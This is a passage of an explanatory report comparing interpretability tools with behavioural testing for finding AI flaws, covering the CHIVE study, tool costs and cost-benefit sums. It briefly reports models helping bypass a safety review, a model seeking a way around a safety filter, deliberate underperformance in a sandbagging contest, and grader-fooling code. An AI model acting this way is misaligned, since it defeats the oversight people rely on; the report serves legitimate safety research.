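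The CHIVE pipeline automates counterfactual edits. It gives a model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. An investigator, typically Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. It then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, editing the prompt, collecting new responses and measuring how much the behaviour's frequency changes. Finally, another model judges how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

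In one investigation, Google's Gemma 3 was explaining a program containing a function called "randomNum". The function takes two numbers named "max" and "min", multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With "max" set to 10 and "min" to 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 responses. Other names that suggest a range also caused the error, so Gemma was evidently relying on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. A purely behavioural method both found and confirmed this naturally occurring wrong algorithm.

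Other causes were less predictable. A model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the investigator changed "hooked on" to "love", the story remained a comedy. Another model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review, but stopped when the investigator removed an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

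To test the reading tools, Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and false if it had changed it by no more than 15. The gap between these thresholds matters because 30 responses give only a rough estimate. If the behaviour's true frequency is 50%, the standard error of each measurement is

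√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.09,

or 9 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two measurements is about 13. A change of 50 points is nearly four times that, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The false claims weren't silly ones, since the investigator had thought each of them promising enough to test.

A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the transcript-only baseline, it received the original conversation and the claim. In the other conditions, it could also call an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. Each autoencoder call could cover up to 32 points in the text.

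None of the three tools improved the predictions for either of the main models under study, Gemma 3 and a smaller model from Alibaba, or for a model that reasons before answering. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues also found no improvement when they tried different settings and rewrote the instructions by hand, or when they had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool.

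The study limited the tools to reading activity because patching or steering would have come close to running the experiment whose result the model was supposed to predict. The negative result therefore doesn't apply to interventions such as suppressing awareness of a grader, which provided some of the best evidence in the system cards.

### Why the readings did not help

The predicting model did use the tools' output. For the function with the misleading names, the natural language autoencoder produced text about a random integer "between min and max", which helped the model identify the names as the cause. But other readings missed the relevant information or were misleading, so the tools gave no overall improvement.

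Karvonen and colleagues think the main difficulty was a lack of information about causes. The readings nearly always mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but a reader could usually see both in the transcript already. Prediction required the connection between them, which the natural language autoencoder stated explicitly for only 0.6% of the true claims. For the rest, the predicting model had to infer the connection from clues, such as a concept appearing near where the behaviour occurred, often in thousands of tokens of output.

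This may also explain why similar tools did better in contests such as the one to find hidden aims. Narrow training leaves traces in a model's activity that give investigators an obvious place to start, but when the prompt causes a natural behaviour, the readings show nothing unusual.

The researchers leave open the cause of the failure. Activity may not contain enough information about causes, in which case investigators would have to trace circuits or study the weights. Alternatively, the activity may contain that information but current tools fail to extract it, or the predicting model may need better ways of using those tools.

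Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. The trained models became much more accurate, coming close to Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour just as well. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the record of past experiments, not from any special access a model has to its own workings.

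### How far the result applies to system cards

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run the model could answer every question in their study by making the edit. Companies mostly use internal tools where no such check exists, for example to find out whether a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested affected what it did. The study's questions are a stand-in for these harder ones, and in their post about the work the researchers give several reasons why the tools might do better on the harder questions.

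Most of the behaviours were fairly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. Writing code to fool a grader is more sophisticated, and the model may represent it more distinctly. Researchers preparing a system card can also concentrate on unusually specific or surprising readings, which may be more informative than average. These points are reasonable, but nobody has yet confirmed them with a similar comparison. Karvonen and colleagues see the tools' failure on simple behaviours with checkable causes as a discouraging sign for harder cases.

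System cards also often make claims about what a model believed, rather than what would have happened with a different prompt. In one Mythos Preview session, a safety filter blocked a command that would have removed permission checks, and the model looked for a way around the filter. The verbaliser's text suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Evidence of such a belief may be valuable in itself, and editing the prompt doesn't measure it directly.

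But Karvonen and colleagues point out that a claim like this usually implies an unstated prediction. Here, the claim is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it thought the workaround was wrong. Their results suggest that readings alone are limited evidence for such predictions. They recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive until they are supported by an experiment that changes the prompt or the model's internal activity, though they acknowledge that a clean experiment is often hard to design.

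They also acknowledge that most case studies in the system cards have no transcript-only comparison. Without one, a reader generally can't tell whether a tool uncovered something new or just repeated what the transcript already suggested. They propose that future cards list separately what anyone could see in the transcript and what only the tool revealed. For the exploit that erased itself, the first list would be long and the second would contain little more than the evidence against the innocent comment.

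Karvonen and colleagues also examined whether reading tools are useful for suggesting hypotheses, a common defence of tools that can't establish which hypothesis is right. They used four published cases in which the natural language autoencoder had suggested a cause, including the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that replied in Russian to English prompts. They described each behaviour to a Claude Opus model without mentioning the cause, and in all four cases it could guess the cause the tool had suggested. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guessing easier. Even so, if a model can produce the same idea from a short description of the behaviour, an informed tester would probably have thought of it too.

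## What each approach costs

Even if an informed tester would probably have had the same idea, reading a model's internals could be worthwhile if it took fewer resources. Few studies report the resources their methods used, and those that do use different units, such as hours, dollars or computing time. The figures are rough, but they show which parts of each approach are resource-intensive.

### Tracing one answer

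To trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues first trained a replacement model, which imitates part of the original using 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For each prompt, a program then draws a graph of the features that influenced one another in producing the answer, and removes the less important ones. The researchers work out what the remaining features respond to and group those with related meanings. Finally, they suppress some of the groups in the original model to check their explanation.

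Researchers train the replacement model once but repeat the other steps for every prompt. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Models now write thousands of words of reasoning on hard problems, and Anthropic expected that tracing those would require better methods, perhaps with help from AI.

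Only about a quarter of attempts give a satisfying account, so if each attempt takes three hours, getting one requires about 12 hours on average. A newcomer would need longer, because the software for exploring the graphs takes time to learn.

### Building the tools

Sparse autoencoders take a lot of computing to train. In 2024 Google DeepMind trained more than 400 for its Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that this took over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Google DeepMind (2024) also put it at about 15% of the computing used to train the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

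The next set of tools covers five sizes of Gemma 3, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first set, and training over 1 trillion parameters, more than 20 times the five models' combined total.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper on these tools, says that such sets take more resources than probes and steering. Tools that follow features across layers are even harder to train, because doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of weights in the tool. McDougall and colleagues trained the kind that Anthropic used for Haiku only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

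An investigator who needs only one tool can spend much less. By a rough estimate, a cross-layer tool takes 210 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. At an illustrative $3 an hour, that comes to about $600 and $11,500, before storage, failed runs and engineers' salaries.

Other people can use a finished tool without paying to build it again. Google released both sets, and Anthropic (2025) released free software for tracing popular models with public weights. Outsiders can't use these tools on a model whose weights are private, but they can test its behaviour if they can send it prompts.

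Each tool is also made for a particular model, so Google had to train a new set for Gemma 3. It saved some work on the chat versions by starting from the tools for the original versions. The bracket strings and sentence pairs that exposed earlier models' shortcuts in behavioural tests can be reused on the next model without changes.

### How far agents have cut the labour

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had GPT-5 mini describe each feature in a graph and then group the descriptions. This takes a person one to two hours per graph. GPT-5 mini did it for about 5 cents on small graphs and 60 cents on large ones, and other models rated its groups at least as easy to interpret as those made by people.

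The pipeline worked well on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In 97 of 100 cases, it found a group of features for the intermediate step, which is Texas in this example. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the structure researchers already knew about. The pipeline also does not take into account where in the network a feature occurs, as human investigators do.

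Patel and colleagues also used it to search for surprises. They labelled graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, had another model pick the ten most interesting, and judged two worth presenting. At 5 cents a graph, the labelling would have cost about $50. But neither was a flaw. In one, the model seemed to be planning to name a river before the text mentioned water. In the other, it was considering several categories of Academy Award at once.

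Checking an explanation is harder to automate than proposing one. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave agents circuits that researchers had already located and asked what each component did. For a ten-component circuit that Llama 3 uses to add three numbers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly, GPT-5.4 described six, and Gemini 3.1 Pro described one.

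In the main test, on 84 small circuits, GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Khan and colleagues also tried Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their step-by-step procedure. The agent intervened on the network in 15 of 31 cases, and in four it inferred the task from examples without loading the model. They conclude that people still need to review the results.

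*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes another system for explaining circuits, which has typically taken several researchers a lot of time. *ADAG* (2026) automates more of the process by finding the important features as well as grouping them. So a first guess that used to take hours now costs cents, though the savings are smaller for a reliable explanation.

### What behavioural tests cost

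In the CHIVE pipeline of Karvonen and colleagues, an investigation consists of 5 to 15 experiments with 30 responses each, so it takes

5 × 30 = 150 to 15 × 30 = 450

new responses. If a response averages 500 tokens and a million tokens cost $1 (both illustrative), 450 responses cost about 23 cents. The investigating model has to read them, which probably costs more.

Finding behaviours worth investigating takes many more responses. Screening 10,000 prompts with 30 responses each requires 300,000 responses, which would cost $150 at the same rate. An activation-reading tool, once built, costs little to use by comparison, since the same study allowed only five calls per question.

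Automated audits can also be cheap. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an agent that looks for signs that a customer has trained a model to ignore its safeguards. When the agent had access to the training data and the model's answers, an average audit took about 24 turns over several minutes and cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the customer's training. More turns and extra tools raised the cost of the audit.

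However, an open-ended behavioural search for unknown flaws can take more computing than building a tool for mechanistic analysis. Training a program to trap KataGo into building rings took about six years of computing on a single V100, an older AI chip, or some 52,600 hours. That is more than the estimate for a cross-layer tool, even allowing for the H100's greater speed.

The table puts some of these figures next to others from earlier studies.

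| Task | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trace a short prompt by hand | Weights | A few hours of a researcher's time |
| Label a finished graph with a language model | Weights, to make the graph | $0.05 to $0.60 |
| Train a cross-layer tool for a 9-billion-parameter model | Weights | About 3,800 H100 hours |
| Write 1,000 contrast-set items | None | About a person-week |
| Run 960 tests of a guard with edited records | Outputs | $3.41 |
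| Investigate one behaviour with CHIVE | Outputs | 150 to 450 responses |
| Audit a customer's trained model | Outputs and training data | About $1 |
| Train an opponent to beat KataGo | Outputs, including move probabilities | About 52,600 V100 hours |

These figures are for carrying out each method, whether or not it finds a flaw. A $1 audit can miss the flaw, and a person-week spent on contrast sets may produce tests for the wrong shortcut. The table also omits the expertise that both approaches need. Internal analysis requires people who can design interventions and interpret the results, while a good test of a co-folding model requires a chemist.

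The UK AI Security Institute's contest over underperforming models is a rare case in which the time allowed for a whole investigation was recorded. Taylor and Bloom, two of the institute's researchers, report that the investigating team had 160 person-hours to work with transcripts, prompts and probes, then another 80 in which it could also train the models. That is 48 person-hours for each of the five models, and the team still classified only two of them correctly.

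For lack of time, the team didn't try further training on every task that involved an agent, so it missed one model's underperformance on a hacking test. Later analysis showed that training would have raised that model's score considerably. After the contest, the researchers tried adding random noise to the models' weights, which took a surprising amount of computing and gave unreliable results. They don't say how the first 160 hours were split between internal and black-box methods, so even with this budget, readers can't tell which was the better use of time.

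### When the extra cost is worth paying

Suppose a company has already tested its cow classifier and is considering internal analysis as well. The analysis pays if

C < Δp × L,

where C is its extra cost, Δp is the extra chance of finding a serious flaw, and L is the loss the company avoids by finding it before release.

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Say there is a 10% chance that the classifier has a serious flaw, and the tests would catch 70% of such flaws. Internal analysis would catch a fifth of the remaining 30%, which is another 6%. Then

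Δp = 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.006.

If the flaw would cost the company $1 million, the analysis is worth $6,000. Forty hours of work at $100 an hour cost $4,000, so the company should pay for the analysis, though other assumptions can reverse this conclusion.

| Assumptions | Value | Cost | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $6,000 | $4,000 | Yes |
| The loss is only $200,000 | $1,200 | $4,000 | No |
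| The analysis catches 1 in 20 of the missed flaws | $1,500 | $4,000 | No |
| It catches 1 in 20, but agents cut the work to 4 hours | $1,500 | $400 | Yes |
| It catches 1 in 20, and the loss is $10 million | $15,000 | $4,000 | Yes |

False alarms add to the cost of an analysis. If the analysis had a 10% chance of wrongly delaying the release, and a delay cost $30,000, the expected cost would rise by $3,000, from $4,000 to $7,000, which is more than the $6,000 benefit. The contest over underperforming models suggests that false alarms are a real concern for both approaches.

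The company should also compare internal analysis with spending the money on more testing. If another $4,000 of testing would catch a quarter of the flaws the tests miss, the extra testing would be worth $7,500 and should come first. The tests would then miss 22.5% of flaws instead of 30%. If internal analysis still caught a fifth of these, it would be worth $4,500, slightly more than it costs.

So far this leaves out the cost of building the tool. If that is B and each use costs c, the average cost over n uses is

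B/n + c.

If a tool costs $200,000 to build and $4,000 per use, and each use brings a benefit of $6,000, the company gains $2,000 per use and breaks even after 100 uses. If agents cut the cost per use to $400, it breaks even after 36. A company with one classifier would be unwise to build such a tool, but a laboratory that audits many versions of a model might recover the cost quickly. A free tool such as Gemma Scope 2 has almost no upfront cost for anyone except Google.

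The hardest number to estimate is the share of flaws missed by behavioural testing that internal analysis would catch, because most published cases include no comparison with further testing on the same budget.

### Where the effort should go

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the field's returns have been "roughly nonexistent" after more than a decade of work and millions of dollars. One of their examples is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers took months to find a group of components involved in one task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

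They also doubt that the project can succeed. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, developers could have built a far simpler model. An explanation short enough to understand must therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

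This is a good argument against hoping to understand a whole model, and the circuits that match a model's right answers but not its errors are an example of what they fear. It is a weaker argument against searching for one wrong algorithm. "Answers 'cow' when it detects grass" is a short, useful explanation even though it leaves out nearly everything else about the network. Their assessment of the returns also predates the 2026 work with natural language autoencoders, which helped Anthropic trace the unwanted Russian replies to faulty training data.

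Hendrycks and Hiscott propose shifting some resources from tracing neurons and circuits to studying patterns of activity across many neurons. They have used these patterns to make models more honest and more resistant to attack. Their approach still requires access to a model's internals, not just its outputs.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced that they would no longer prioritise sparse autoencoders. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, the results had been disappointing, and the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. That is a fair reason to avoid a resource-intensive tool for this purpose. It is less relevant to unknown flaws, because someone must specify harmful intent as the target before a baseline can detect it.

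The company still released Gemma Scope 2 that December. McDougall and colleagues write that they are less excited about inventing new kinds of sparse autoencoder, but are interested in using them to debug strange behaviour and analyse large circuits. They also hope others will work on comparisons with simple baselines, including black-box ones.

Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind both sets of tools, once believed that interpretability could realistically provide highly reliable safeguards for very advanced AI. In 2025 he argued that neither internal nor black-box methods are likely to do so. He wrote that internal tools miss things and that it is extremely hard to prove a network contains no mechanism for deception. He still wants developers to use these tools as one of several layers of defence, though he thinks reading a model's written reasoning is probably an easier place to start.

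Probes take very little compute to run, so a developer can use them on every conversation and save checks that need more compute for the ones they flag. If a probe flagged 1% of a million conversations, a second model would have to check only 10,000 more carefully. But someone has to train each probe to detect a particular kind of behaviour, so probes are better for monitoring known dangers than for discovering unknown ones.

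Nanda also argues that an internal tool can be a useful addition even if it is no more accurate than the alternatives, as long as it tends to make different mistakes.

### Whether two methods miss the same flaws

Suppose that behavioural tests and internal analysis each miss 30% of flaws. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given flaw is

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09,

or 9%. If they miss exactly the same flaws, using both still misses 30%, and the company has paid for the second method without gaining anything. Most real pairs of methods probably fall in between. With a correlation of ρ between their misses, the joint rate is

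0.09 + 0.21ρ,

so a correlation of 0.5 gives 19.5%. It is also possible to do better than 9%, if one method is especially good at finding what the other misses.

In the cow classifier example, with a 10% chance of a flaw and a loss of $1 million, adding the second method is worth $21,000 if the two methods' misses are independent. It is worth $10,500 at a correlation of 0.5 and $2,100 at 0.9. At a cost of $4,000, the second method pays for itself only if the correlation is below about 0.81.

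A weak method can therefore be a better addition to the tests than a strong one. An internal tool that catches 20% of flaws, independently of the tests, reduces the share missed from 30% to 24%, while one that catches the same 70% as the tests doesn't reduce it at all.

The two approaches probably overlap considerably. The readings Karvonen and colleagues studied mostly repeated what was already visible in the transcript. The same person or AI agent often both chooses the tests and interprets the features, and may overlook the same possibility each time, as AuditBench's agents did with the hard-coded answers.

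Behavioural tests and internal tools should miss fewer of the same problems when the tests fail for a reason that doesn't affect the tools. For example, a model may behave well because it recognises a test. Barez and colleagues regard internal and black-box methods as complementary because a black-box test can reveal a failure without explaining its cause.

AuditBench ran every tool on the same 56 models, so researchers could use its records to count how often an internal tool succeeded on models where the best black-box tools failed. That count would be more useful for dividing a budget than each tool's average success rate.
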